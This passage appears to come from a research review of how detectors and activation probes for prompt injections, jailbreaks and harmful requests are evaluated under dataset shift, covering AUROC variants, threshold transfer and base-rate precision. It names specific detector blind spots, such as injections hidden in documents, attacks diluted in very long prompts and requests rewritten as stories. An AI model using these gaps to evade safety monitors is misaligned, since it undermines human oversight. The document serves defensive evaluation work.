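The method comes from research on domain generalisation, which trains models on data from several domains and tests them on a new one. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common testbed, DomainBed, because earlier studies had used different datasets, models and ways of choosing settings. It found that careful ordinary training on the pooled data did as well as methods designed for new domains. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) introduced a benchmark of distribution shifts that occur in practice. Fomin credits both works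 with establishing the protocol and says that only its use on datasets of malicious prompts is new.

Fomin collected 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, and merged one small dataset into another for testing. The experiment compared leave-one-dataset-out with five-fold cross-validation for probes on four language models:

| Model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, leave-one-dataset-out | Reported gap (points) |
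|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The AUROCs in the last row differ by 16.9 points, slightly more than the gap the paper reports. A larger Llama model with 70 billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.910 under leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, but Fomin did not run cross-validation on it because of the cost.

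For six datasets with official test sets, Fomin also compared the accuracy of Llama probes trained with and without data from the same source. Without that data, accuracy was 25.4 points lower on Jayavibhav, a mixture of injections, jailbreaks and benign prompts (69.1% rather than 94.5%). It was 20.1 points lower on a set of attempts to extract a password, but only 1.2 points lower on SafeGuard, another mixed set. These differences are approximate because the official test sets and the leave-one-dataset-out data contain different prompts.

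Some of the AUROC gap may come from how Fomin combined the results. Because AUROC can't be computed on a single-class dataset, Fomin pooled the scores from all 17 classifiers. Suppose the classifier tested on A scores a harmful prompt at 0.4 and a benign one at 0.2, while the classifier tested on C scores a harmful prompt at 0.9 and a benign one at 0.6. Each ranks its own two prompts correctly, for an AUROC of 1. When the scores are pooled, A's harmful prompt ranks below C's benign one, and the AUROC falls to 3/4. The classifiers in cross-validation train on nearly the same mixture, so their scores should be on more similar scales.

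The single-class datasets might also explain the gap, since a probe can easily predict their labels by recognising the dataset. Fomin therefore repeated the comparison on mixed-class datasets only, leaving out one that was 95% malicious. The weighted average gap over the other five was 12.5 points, with a range of 3.4 to 22.2, so the drop is not confined to single-class datasets. Several single-class benign datasets reduced the overall gap, because the probe did almost perfectly on them under both designs.

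The scores on held-out datasets are probably also too high because the paper compares the four models using the layer and token position with the best leave-one-dataset-out accuracy for each, so the test data influenced the choice. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. One of DomainBed's rules, as *SAND-mask* (2021) describes it, is to apply leave-one-out to the training domains alone. With three datasets, A, B and C, an evaluator who wants to test on C would train on A and test on B, do the reverse, choose the layer with the better average, and then train on A and B together. With 17 datasets, this requires training 136 extra classifiers for every setting considered. That is feasible for logistic regression, which Fomin could train in minutes, but could take too much compute for a fine-tuned guard model.

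Fomin found that 10.5% of prompts had an exact copy in another dataset. All of these were benign prompts shared between benign-only datasets. Leaving out one dataset does not remove the copies in the others, so some supposedly new benign prompts were also in the training data. Fomin expects that removing the duplicates would widen the gap.

The headline figures are less specific to harmful requests than they appear. AdvBench and HarmBench together supply 920 of the 105,000 prompts, less than 1%, while about a quarter come from three datasets of injections hidden in emails, code, tables or tool outputs. Fomin works for Zenity, a security company, and so has a professional interest in such detectors, but the main finding lowers the score of Fomin's own classifier.

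Fomin tried seven ways to improve accuracy on held-out datasets, six of them on Llama-3.1-8B and the last on Gemma-3-27B:

| Repair | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Train against a second classifier that tries to identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight prompts by 1/(size of their dataset) | −1.0 |
| Weight prompts by 1/√(size of their dataset) | −0.5 |
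| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance harmful and benign prompts within each dataset | 0.0 |
| Set 22 dataset-dependent sparse features to zero | +0.7 |

The paper compares these changes in accuracy with the 8.4-point gap, which is a difference in AUROC. Still, no repair raised average accuracy by as much as one point. Some averages combine large gains and losses. Removing the 16 directions raised accuracy by 21.4 points on one set of email injections and lowered it by 34.4 on a set of injections in tool outputs. The first repair's results were also unstable across training runs. Fomin did not search exhaustively for the best settings, so one of these methods might still work. The results are consistent with Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's finding that special methods offered little improvement over careful ordinary training.

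### Leave-one-category-out

Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation is too easy when the training pool contains datasets similar to the held-out one. Suppose datasets A and B contain the same kind of blunt request, and dataset C contains a different kind. A classifier tested on A has already trained on similar requests from B. To measure transfer to a new kind of request, the evaluator has to hold out A and B together and train only on C. This requires training a separate classifier for each held-out category of request.

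Fomin's results show how much a related dataset can matter:

| Category | Accuracy, one dataset held out | Accuracy, whole category held out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (AdvBench, HarmBench) | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Injections in external material | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Benign prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

Accuracy on harmful requests fell by 26.5 points when neither AdvBench nor HarmBench was in the training data. Fomin attributes the drop to the two datasets producing unusually similar activations. Average accuracy on jailbreaks and injections hardly changed. On one set of email injections, accuracy rose by 9.9 points when the other injection datasets were left out of training, so more training data from the same category does not always help.

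When an evaluator holds out whole categories of prompts, defining the categories narrowly makes the test easier. The evaluator also has to hold out categories of benign prompts, not just attacks. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) left out one of four families of attack at a time and reports a mean recall of 99.98% with no false positives. It split the benign prompts at random, so although the recall applies to new families of attack, the false positive rate applies only to familiar kinds of benign prompt.

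### Shifts expected in deployment

A developer who knows how a classifier will be used can choose which changes from the training data to test. For example, the developer might train on A and B, then test on C, on long documents with a request from A hidden inside, and on conversations that become harmful over several turns. In principle, this requires training only one classifier. The scores estimate performance under the tested changes, but not under changes the developer didn't anticipate.

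In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used this design to evaluate probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They measured nine error rates, four on benign prompts and five on attacks. The training data included short prompts and multi-turn conversations but no long prompts, and they chose thresholds on a validation set of short prompts only. Every test set differed from both the training and the validation data, so they could not tune the thresholds on the kind of data they would test on. For example, none of the ordinary benign prompts in the validation set involved coding, but all of those in the test set did.

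The change from short to long prompts was the hardest for the existing probes. The researchers made long prompts by surrounding requests with code from public repositories. The long benign prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
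| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest average over short windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Highest single tokens, 20-head version | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |

If the first probe averages its scores over all tokens, a 900-token attack in a 900,000-token prompt contributes only 0.1% of the result, which would explain why the probe failed. An attention probe gives more weight to tokens that seem relevant, but the surrounding code still outweighed most attacks. Taking the highest score of any single token caught every long attack, but one version also flagged most long benign prompts. The researchers selected a probe that averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It did almost as well as an attention probe trained on long prompts, without the 22-fold increase in training cost.

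The researchers weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks in their overall error rate, because real attacks are rare. The attention probe's test error was 3.53% and the selected probe's was 2.64%, although the attention probe missed 88% of long attacks and the selected probe missed 3%. The selected probe still missed 42.5% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. Many of the overall comparisons have wide error bars, and outsiders cannot repeat them exactly because some of the data are private user traffic.

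Differences that developers create between training and test data can be milder than the difference between training data and real traffic. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe at the AI developer Reflection AI to flag harmful passages in transcripts of AI agents, including users' requests and the agents' work. They measured AUROC over false positive rates of up to 10%, rescaled so that chance is 0.5. Within a large set of synthetic transcripts, they trained the probe on one condition and tested it on another, such as training on simulated tools and testing on real ones. The score changed by at most 0.012 in five of six such tests and fell by 0.029 in the sixth.

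When trained only on synthetic transcripts, the same probe design scored 0.937 on new synthetic transcripts but only 0.698 on transcripts from deployment and outside vendors. When the researchers replaced some of the synthetic training data with transcripts from those sources, the second score rose to 0.836. That improvement is useful to Reflection AI, but 0.836 doesn't measure transfer to an unfamiliar source, because the training data now included transcripts from the same sources as the test.

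False alarm rates varied just as much between sources. Alfano and colleagues set the thresholds of their main probe so that it flagged at most 5% of benign validation transcripts. At those thresholds, the probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 benign coding sessions from an outside dataset and 19.3% (standard error 8.6 percentage points) of benign transcripts from one vendor.

### Guard models with undisclosed training data

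All the designs above require the evaluator to know what data the classifier was trained on. Many developers release guard models without publishing all of their training prompts. If such a model scores well on a test dataset, nobody outside the company can tell whether the dataset was new to the model, similar to its training data or included in it. The score may still help an operator choose a product, but it does not show how well the model handles prompts that differ from its training data.

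Comparisons between guards and probes are difficult to interpret when one's training data may be closer to the test prompts than the other's. Fomin set the probe's threshold so that it flagged 3.0% of benign prompts, the same as Llama Guard. Llama Guard then flagged 97.4% of the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, and the probe flagged 63.9%. The probe had not trained on the dataset it was tested on. Meta trained Llama Guard to recognise the kind of conversational harms found in AdvBench and HarmBench, and both datasets were public before it released the version that Fomin tested. Llama Guard's lead could come from better training, from training data closer to the test prompts, or from both.

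A guard can also look worse than it is when it is compared with models whose training data was closer to the test dataset. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports an F1 of 82.7% for a small probe on BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful and harmless answers. The guard models WildGuard, MD-Judge and Llama Guard 2 scored 84.4%, 86.7% and 71.8%. These scores rank the models by how well they transfer only if BeaverTails differed equally from the training data of all four.

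Probes have a weaker form of the problem, because the underlying language model may have been trained on the test data even when the probe was not. Fomin excluded each held-out dataset from the probe's training data, but Meta has not published Llama's full pretraining data, which may include AdvBench.

An evaluator can reduce uncertainty about whether a guard saw the test prompts in training by writing or collecting prompts after the guard's release. If the guard does much better on an older public dataset than on new prompts of the same kind, a likely reason is that it was trained on the older prompts or similar ones, but the new prompts may also be harder.

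### From test datasets to future prompts

David and Fomin, who tested probes on 13 datasets, call strict leave-one-dataset-out "the deployment condition" because the probe has never seen the benchmark it is tested on. A deployed classifier also meets unfamiliar prompts, but those prompts aren't a random selection from published datasets. Researchers create datasets to study particular attacks, and evaluators choose those that are public and convenient. The average over held-out datasets therefore depends on which datasets are included. Fomin's Llama probe averaged 80.6% accuracy over 17 equally weighted datasets. Without the five benign-only datasets, the same probe would average 75.2%.

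Fomin acknowledges this dependence and notes that an unrepresentative collection can make the result too optimistic or too pessimistic. It helps to choose datasets with different kinds of attack and different formats, because the evaluator is then more likely to find a weakness, but the average still doesn't predict how well a classifier will work on a particular service. A sample of that service's own traffic is better evidence, as the drop to 0.698 in Alfano and colleagues' experiment shows, but usually only the service's operator can obtain one.

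A fixed test dataset also doesn't show how attackers adapt to the classifier. Alfano and colleagues replayed recorded attacks by an automated red-teaming agent against Reflection AI's model. Without the probe, 8.27% of attacks succeeded. With it, 0.56% succeeded without being flagged. However, the agent had received no feedback from the probe, so it could not look for attacks that the probe would miss. Even among these recorded attacks, 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours had at least one successful attack that the probe did not flag. Fomin treats adaptive attacks as a separate test and cites a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues, who got past twelve recent defences by adapting their attacks to them.

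## Scoring one source–target pair

The score for a given source and target depends on the threshold and on which benign prompts the evaluator compares with the harmful ones. At a threshold of 0.5, for example, Fomin's probe flagged about 70% of the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, along with 6.8% of benign prompts. At a higher threshold, where it flagged only 0.4% of benign prompts, it flagged 46% of the harmful ones.

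### Three versions of AUROC

Write AUROC(H, B) for a classifier's AUROC on a set of harmful prompts H and a set of benign prompts B. If dataset *i* has harmful prompts H*ᵢ* and benign prompts B*ᵢ*, an evaluator can compute three different quantities:

| Version | What it compares | When it is undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Within-dataset AUROC | H*ᵢ* with B*ᵢ* | The target has only one class |
| Pooled AUROC | All harmful prompts in the collection with all benign ones | The whole collection has only one class |
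| Shared-benign AUROC | H*ᵢ* with one fixed pool of benign prompts, the same for every target | The target has no harmful prompts |

Pooled AUROC gives one number for a whole collection of targets, not one for each pair. It is a weighted average over every combination of a harmful set and a benign set:

pooled AUROC = Σ*ᵢ* Σ*ⱼ* *hᵢ* × *bⱼ* × AUROC(H*ᵢ*, B*ⱼ*)

Here *hᵢ* is the share of all harmful prompts that come from dataset *i*, and *bⱼ* is the share of all benign prompts that come from dataset *j*.

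Suppose a classifier gives the harmful prompts in dataset A scores of 0.9 and 0.8 and the benign ones 0.7 and 0.6. In dataset B, the harmful prompts score 0.5 and 0.4 and the benign ones 0.3 and 0.2. Within each dataset, every harmful prompt scores higher than every benign one, so both AUROCs are 1. But B's harmful prompts score lower than A's benign prompts, so when the datasets are pooled, 4 of the 16 harmful–benign pairs are ranked incorrectly and the AUROC falls to 0.75. This can happen even with a single classifier. Leave-one-dataset-out has the added complication that separately trained classifiers can score on different scales.

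The pooled figure also depends on how many prompts of each class a dataset supplies. Suppose the scores stay in the same ranges, but A supplies 90% of the harmful prompts and 10% of the benign ones, and B supplies the rest. Only 1% of the comparisons are then between B's harmful prompts and A's benign ones, and the pooled AUROC is 0.99. If A and B swap proportions, 81% of the comparisons are of that kind and the pooled AUROC is 0.19. Both within-dataset AUROCs are still 1. *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) describes a similar fault in Pinned AUC, a measure of bias in text classifiers that is calculated on a mix of examples from one subgroup and a random sample of the whole dataset. The measure gave different values for the same bias when the class balance of the background data changed.

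Judging by the dataset sizes Fomin gives, only about 2% of the comparisons behind the pooled AUROC of 0.912 are between two prompts from the same dataset. The six within-dataset AUROCs range from 0.655 on BIPIA, a set of injections in emails, code and tables, to 0.994 on SafeGuard, so the pooled figure is a poor guide to performance on either dataset.

A pooled AUROC can also be too high. Suppose the prompts in an all-harmful dataset score 0.9 and 0.8, and those in an all-benign dataset score 0.2 and 0.1. The pooled AUROC is 1, even if the classifier has only learned to tell the two datasets apart. A within-dataset AUROC can't reveal this problem, because it is undefined when a dataset contains only one class. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, found that every AdvBench prompt ends in a full stop and almost no Alpaca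 prompt does, so the final punctuation mark alone separates the two with an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer stripped this punctuation from all prompts before running experiments.

Shared-benign AUROC does not remove that risk, because the benign pool may also differ from the harmful prompts in style, but it can be used with more datasets. David and Fomin used it because nine of their 13 benchmarks contain harmful prompts but only four contain both classes. Because every target uses the same pool, differences between targets' scores also can't come from some having easier benign prompts. However, David and Fomin warn that differences in scale between their leave-one-dataset-out classifiers affect the absolute values, and they draw their conclusions from changes in AUROC between versions of a probe. An evaluator can avoid this scale problem by keeping the benign pool out of training and scoring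 it with the same classifier as the target's harmful prompts.

Earlier research on bias in text classifiers used similar comparisons. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) compares a subgroup's positive examples with negative examples from the background data, which corresponds to shared-benign AUROC. It also compares the subgroup's negative examples with the background's positive ones. An all-benign dataset such as Dolly could be scored in this second way, by ranking its prompts against a fixed pool of harmful ones.

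The choice of benign pool can change which classifier looks better. Llorente-Saguer compared the harmful prompts in HarmBench first with everyday Alpaca instructions and then with the safe near misses from XSTest:

| Classifier | AUROC, Alpaca | AUROC, XSTest | Caught at 1% false positives, Alpaca | Caught at 1% false positives, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.998 | 0.999 | 100.0% | 99.0% |
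| Llama Guard 3 | 0.992 | 0.983 | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.990 | 0.816 | 84.5% | 30.5% |
| Llorente-Saguer's probe, mean of 12 models | 0.961 | 0.973 | 59.6% | 76.9% |

ShieldGemma beats the probe when the benign prompts come from Alpaca and loses clearly when they come from XSTest. Mixing the two sets would hide this difference, and the AUROC would depend on their proportions.

### Similar AUROC, different detection rates

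AUROC averages the true positive rate over all false positive rates from 0 to 100%, but an operator who can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of benign prompts needs good performance at rates of 1% or below. If 20 of 1,000 benign prompts score above every harmful prompt and the other 980 score below every harmful prompt, AUROC is 0.98, yet the classifier catches no harmful prompts at a false positive rate of 1%.

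Llorente-Saguer tested how much this matters on 12 language models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. The models came from four families, each with a base model, an instruction-tuned model and an "abliterated" one, whose refusal mechanism other developers had removed. Llorente-Saguer fitted each probe on 100 AdvBench prompts and 100 Alpaca prompts, and chose the layer using another 50 from each. The test set contained further prompts from both datasets, along with HarmBench, JailbreakBench (100 harmful requests) and XSTest's safe prompts, none of which were used to fit the probes or choose the layer.

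The simplest probe subtracts the average activations of benign prompts from those of harmful prompts, and scores a new prompt by how far its activations lie in the resulting direction. A second method starts from that direction and adjusts it to maximise a smooth approximation of AUROC on the fitting data. These are the averages over the 12 models:

| Method | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught at 1% false positives |
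|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 0.975 | 70.6% |
| Direction adjusted for AUROC | 0.982 | 79.7% |

A difference of 0.007 in AUROC corresponds to a difference of nine percentage points in detection. The contrast was greater when Llorente-Saguer applied the simple direction from the base version of Gemma 3 to the instruction-tuned version. AUROC fell from 0.979 with the tuned model's own direction to 0.922, while detection fell from 75.1% to 17.5%. ShieldGemma, with an AUROC of 0.939 on the whole test set, caught 30.4%. The contrast was sharper still in David and Fomin's results, where two versions of a Llama probe had AUROCs of 0.900 and 0.911 on HarmBench but caught 4.5% and 44.8% of its prompts at a 1% false-positive rate.

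Two features of the 12-model study make its averages look better than a deployer should expect. First, 870 of the 1,420 test prompts come from AdvBench and Alpaca, the datasets used for fitting. The adjusted probe caught 86.7% of harmful prompts on AdvBench against Alpaca, compared with 59.6% on HarmBench against Alpaca. Second, Llorente-Saguer read the detection rates off the test set's own curve of true against false positive rates, which amounts to setting the threshold with the test labels. The rates are also imprecise, because only seven or eight of the 750 benign prompts lie above such a threshold. For one model, the 95% interval ran from 46% to 84%.

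### Where the threshold comes from

A deployed classifier needs a threshold before it meets the prompts it will judge. Published studies follow several rules, and not all of them are open to a deployer:

| Threshold | What it requires from the target | Usable without target labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 | Nothing | Yes |
| Carried over: set to flag, say, 1% of the source's benign prompts | Nothing | Yes |
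| Reset (matched): set to flag 1% of the target's benign prompts | Prompts known to be benign | No |
| Chosen for the best F1 on the target | Labelled prompts of both classes | No |

A threshold of 0.5 makes sense when the scores are accurate probabilities and a false alarm is as bad as a miss, but under distribution shift the scores are often inaccurate. In Fomin's experiment, the threshold with the best F1 ranged from 0.01 on BIPIA to 0.73 on Jayavibhav. Using 0.5 instead lowered F1 by 17 points on BIPIA and by less than one point on Jayavibhav. Finding the best thresholds requires labelled prompts from each dataset.

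A threshold chosen for a specific purpose, such as limiting false alarms to 1%, may not achieve it when carried over to new prompts. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) uses the term "calibration transfer" for a threshold's ability to keep its intended false positive rate when the benign prompts change. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026), a threshold set on SafeGuard to flag 5% of benign prompts flagged 27% to 31% of XSTest's safe prompts. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) likewise found that a threshold set on one dataset did not suit another. In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), the main probes at their carried-over thresholds blocked most of the harmless requests that the researchers had matched to harmful ones.

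Resetting the threshold on the target dataset controls the false positive rate almost by definition. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* split XSTest's 250 safe prompts in half at random 100 times, set the threshold on one half and measured the false positive rate on the other. The rate was near 5%, as it would be for any scoring method, because the two halves are random samples from the same set. The informative result is the share of unsafe prompts caught at that rate, which was 81.1% for one type of probe and 50.7% for another.

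*The Entanglement Wall* recommends using separate data for setting the threshold and for the final test. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a re-evaluation of prompt-injection detectors, sets its 1% threshold on the same benign prompts that it then tests, and acknowledges that this favours the detectors. With separate data, a result from a reset threshold is still useful because it estimates what an operator could achieve after collecting and checking some benign prompts from the service, which is much easier than collecting harmful ones.

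An operator with no labels at all can come close to this if harmful prompts are rare. Let π be the share of harmful prompts in the traffic and *q* the share of all prompts that the classifier flags. Then

*q* = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR, so FPR ≤ *q* / (1 − π)

An operator can limit false alarms by setting the threshold to flag a fixed share of unlabelled traffic. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful and the operator flags the highest-scoring 1%, the false positive rate (FPR) cannot exceed 1.001%. This method doesn't measure how many harmful prompts the classifier misses. It also fails when harmful prompts are common, because if 7% of prompts are harmful, flagging 1% of traffic limits the true positive rate (TPR) to one in seven.

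*Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a security product, uses one threshold for all its datasets. The threshold maximises F1 on predictions for held-out prompts, subject to a false positive rate of at most 1% over all datasets combined. This is closer to deployment than setting a separate threshold for each dataset, although choosing the threshold still uses labels from the datasets being scored. *Gate AI* also calculates the threshold each dataset would need for the same false positive rate, and reports the standard deviation of the differences from the common threshold. A large standard deviation means that no single threshold suits all the datasets, but a small one doesn't show that the common threshold suits them, because the standard deviation would be zero if every dataset needed a threshold 0.3 higher.

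### Bad thresholds and bad rankings

A classifier can miss harmful prompts in a new dataset because the threshold is in the wrong place, or because harmful prompts no longer score higher than benign ones. A new threshold can correct only the first fault. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) gives examples of both from prompt injection. Biswas tested ProtectAI's detector and two sizes of Meta's Prompt-Guard 2 (86 million and 22 million parameters) without retraining them. For each detector, Biswas set a threshold that flagged 1% of 399 benign prompts from a public injection dataset, then kept it for every other test. These thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028, so a threshold of 0.5 would have caught even fewer attacks.

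The intended 1% false positive rate did not hold. On NotInject, a set of benign prompts containing words typical of injections, the detectors flagged 46%, 19% and 13% of the prompts. Miss rates ranged from 1% for one detector on jailbreaks to 97% for another on "hijack" injections, which are instructions hidden in a document to do something such as encode or translate the answer. The change of dataset does not explain all the misses, because at the same thresholds the detectors also missed 53% to 84% of the attacks in the dataset that supplied the benign prompts.

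Biswas then reset the thresholds to flag 1% of each target's own benign prompts:

| Detector and target | AUROC | Missed, carried-over threshold | Benign flagged, carried-over threshold | Missed, reset threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI, jailbreaks | 0.986 | 13.6% | 1.3% | 14.1% |
| ProtectAI, hijack injections | 0.424 | 69.3% | 39.7% | 99.3% |
| Prompt-Guard 86M, scams and misinformation | 0.894 | 21.7% | 14.5% | 68.3% |
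| Prompt-Guard 86M, hijack injections | 0.625 | 69.3% | 14.5% | 96.0% |
| Prompt-Guard 22M, hijack injections | 0.585 | 96.7% | 2.7% | 100.0% |

Resetting the threshold increased the miss rate in every row. With the carried-over thresholds, the detectors had caught some of the hidden injections only because they also flagged many benign documents. On hijack injections, ProtectAI's detector flagged 30.7% of the attacks and 39.7% of the benign documents, so a flag was slight evidence that the document was safe. Changing the threshold can't fix this because it doesn't change how the detector ranks the documents.

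Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, behaved differently from the other three detectors. Biswas asked it whether a text contained an injection and used the probability of "yes" as the score. On hijack injections its AUROC was 0.909, but at the carried-over threshold it missed 80.5% of them while flagging only 0.1% of benign documents. Biswas attributes the misses purely to the threshold. A lower threshold would catch more attacks, but the comparison of reset thresholds covers only the other three detectors, and an AUROC near 0.9 doesn't guarantee a low miss rate after a reset. Prompt-Guard 86M had an AUROC of 0.894 on scams and misinformation and still missed 68.3% after its threshold was reset.

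Researchers can test whether a classifier ranks the target's prompts badly by using the target's labels to choose the best threshold. No deployer could do this, but if even that threshold fails, the ranking is at fault. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) applied this test to probes on models that read images as well as text. After transfer to a new benchmark, with a target of 5% false positives, the probes caught 6.4% to 14.4% of hazards when the researchers reset the threshold on benign examples. They caught 6.9% to 14.8% with a threshold chosen from the test labels, while probes trained on the new benchmark caught 34.4% to 88.9%. Shire and Kim got a similar result for their DeBERTa detector, which wrongly flagged at least 15.5% of difficult benign prompts at every threshold that caught at least half the attacks.

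### Scores as probabilities

Biswas also tested calibration, which is how well scores match actual frequencies. Of the prompts that a calibrated classifier scores at 0.8, 80% are harmful. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts prompts into bins by score:

ECE = Σ*ᵦ* (*nᵦ* / *N*) × |mean score in bin *b* − share of attacks in bin *b*|

Here *nᵦ* is the number of prompts in bin *b* and *N* is the total. Prompt-Guard 86M had an error of 0.062 on a set of 60 scam and misinformation injections and 778 benign documents, but Biswas found an error of 0.907 on the attacks alone. The set contains so few attacks that low scores for nearly all of them barely affect the usual measure.

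The second number is better read as a measure of how low the attacks score, since it doesn't by itself show poor calibration. When every prompt is an attack, the error is one minus the average score, so 0.907 means that the attacks scored 0.093 on average. A classifier that gave all 838 texts a score of 60/838, or 0.07, couldn't tell any two texts apart, but it would be perfectly calibrated on the full set and have an attack-only error of 0.93.

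Biswas further reports that the missed attacks scored close to zero, averaging at most 0.01. Biswas acknowledges that this follows mostly from the low thresholds, since an attack that the detector misses at a threshold of 0.004 must score below 0.004. Still, an operator who sent only uncertain cases, with scores near 0.5, to a human reviewer would not catch these attacks.

### When harmful prompts are rare

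Precision falls as harmful prompts become rarer:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

A classifier with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 1% has a precision of 0.80/0.81, or about 99%, on a benchmark where half the prompts are harmful. At a service where one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, its precision is about 7%. Out of 100,000 prompts, it flags 80 of the 100 harmful ones and 999 of the 99,900 benign ones, so only 80 of its 1,079 flags are correct.

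Shire and Kim made the same calculation for their detectors. When the number of benign prompts per injection rose from nine to 999, DeBERTa's precision fell from 89.3% to 7.0%, and DistilBERT's fell from 81.3% to 3.8%.

Whether 7% is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. If the service blocks flagged prompts, it turns away about 12 harmless requests for each harmful one it stops. If a flag only triggers a slower, more accurate check, that check runs on about 1.1% of traffic, which may be manageable. For half the flags to be correct at the same true positive rate, the false positive rate would have to be 0.08%. A test set with 750 benign prompts is too small to measure a rate that low, because the expected number of false alarms would be less than one.

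The false positive rate is an average over different kinds of benign prompt. If 2% of a service's benign prompts are near misses, and the classifier flags 31% of those and 1% of the rest, the overall rate is 1.6%. Testing only on everyday instructions would give a rate of 1% and a precision of 7% instead of the actual 5%.

### A complete report of one pair

Biswas's results for Prompt-Guard 86M contain most of what a reader needs to judge one pair. Only the precision figures below are added, calculated from the published rates:

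| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Classifier and its training data | Prompt-Guard 2 86M as Meta released it, with no retraining |
| Data for setting the threshold | 399 benign prompts from a public injection dataset |
| Target, with the number of prompts in each class | 60 documents with scam or misinformation injections, 778 benign documents |
| AUROC and the benign prompts behind it | 0.894, within-dataset |
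| Rates at the carried-over threshold | At 0.004, catches 78.3% of attacks and flags 14.5% of benign documents |
| Rates at the reset threshold | At 0.013, catches 31.7% of attacks and flags about 1% of benign documents |
| Precision at a stated share of attacks | With 1 attack in 1,000: 0.5% at the carried-over threshold, 3% at the reset one |

If the evaluator trained the classifier, the first row should name the source dataset and its labelling rule, and the third row should give the target's rule. Each rate needs a confidence interval. With only 60 attacks, the 95% interval for the 21.7% miss rate runs from 12% to 33%. The evaluator should also report false positive rates separately for everyday prompts and near misses, and for each user group where the data identify them.

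## Whether a transfer score measures detection of harm

A classifier can score well on a new dataset without detecting harm. If the harmful prompts in both the source and target datasets often mention bombs and the benign ones never do, a classifier that only counts the word "bomb" can score well on both. A classifier can also score badly for reasons that have little to do with what it detects, such as a badly set threshold.

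One argument that probes don't detect harm, which several later studies set out to test, starts from bad transfer scores. Wang and colleagues made it in September 2025, and the *Findings* of the ACL, a conference on language technology, published it in July 2026. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A classifier that detects harm should stay accurate on harmful prompts from new datasets.
2. Probes lose their accuracy on such prompts.
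3. Probes therefore detect something else.

A classifier that detects something other than harm would be relying on shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the source data but are unrelated to harm. Wang and colleagues identify two such shortcuts, the way harmful datasets phrase their instructions and trigger words such as "kill".

### How far accuracy falls

Wang and colleagues trained probes on seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The benign training prompts came from Alpaca. The harmful ones came from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, two collections of harmful questions, and no dataset supplied more than 500 prompts. The researchers then tested the 14 probes on held-out prompts from the same datasets and on three datasets that were new to the probes:

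| Harmful training prompts | Accuracy, same datasets | HarmBench flagged | AdvBench flagged | Dolly (benign) flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100.0% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% | 12.4–20.8% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4% | 0.0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% | 4.8–11.0% |

A larger model did not help. With either source, the probe on Llama-3.1-70B caught fewer HarmBench prompts than the one on Llama-3.1-8B.

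Accuracy at a fixed threshold can collapse while the ranking survives, and Wang and colleagues report no AUROC. Their figures still limit how much a better threshold could have helped. Nine of the 14 probes flagged a larger share of Dolly than of HarmBench. The Llama-3.1-70B probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions, for example, flagged 5.4% of Dolly and 0.5% of HarmBench. Raising its threshold can only lower both figures, so no threshold that flags 5.4% of Dolly or less would catch more than 0.5% of HarmBench. A single pair of rates says much less about AUROC, which can lie anywhere in this range:

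(1 − FPR) × TPR ≤ AUROC ≤ 1 − FPR × (1 − TPR)

Here that means anything from 0.005 to 0.946. Even at 0.946, the probe would be useless to an operator who can tolerate few false alarms.

A stronger objection is that a few hundred questions from one collection are a narrow source. Fomin also trained probes on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, but with 16 datasets each time:

| Training data for the Llama-3.1-8B probe | HarmBench flagged | Dolly flagged |
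|---|---|---|
| Alpaca and ForbiddenQuestions | 7.5% | 5.8% |
| Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval | 29.0% | 14.0% |
| Fomin's datasets, without the one tested | 42.8% | 0.4% |

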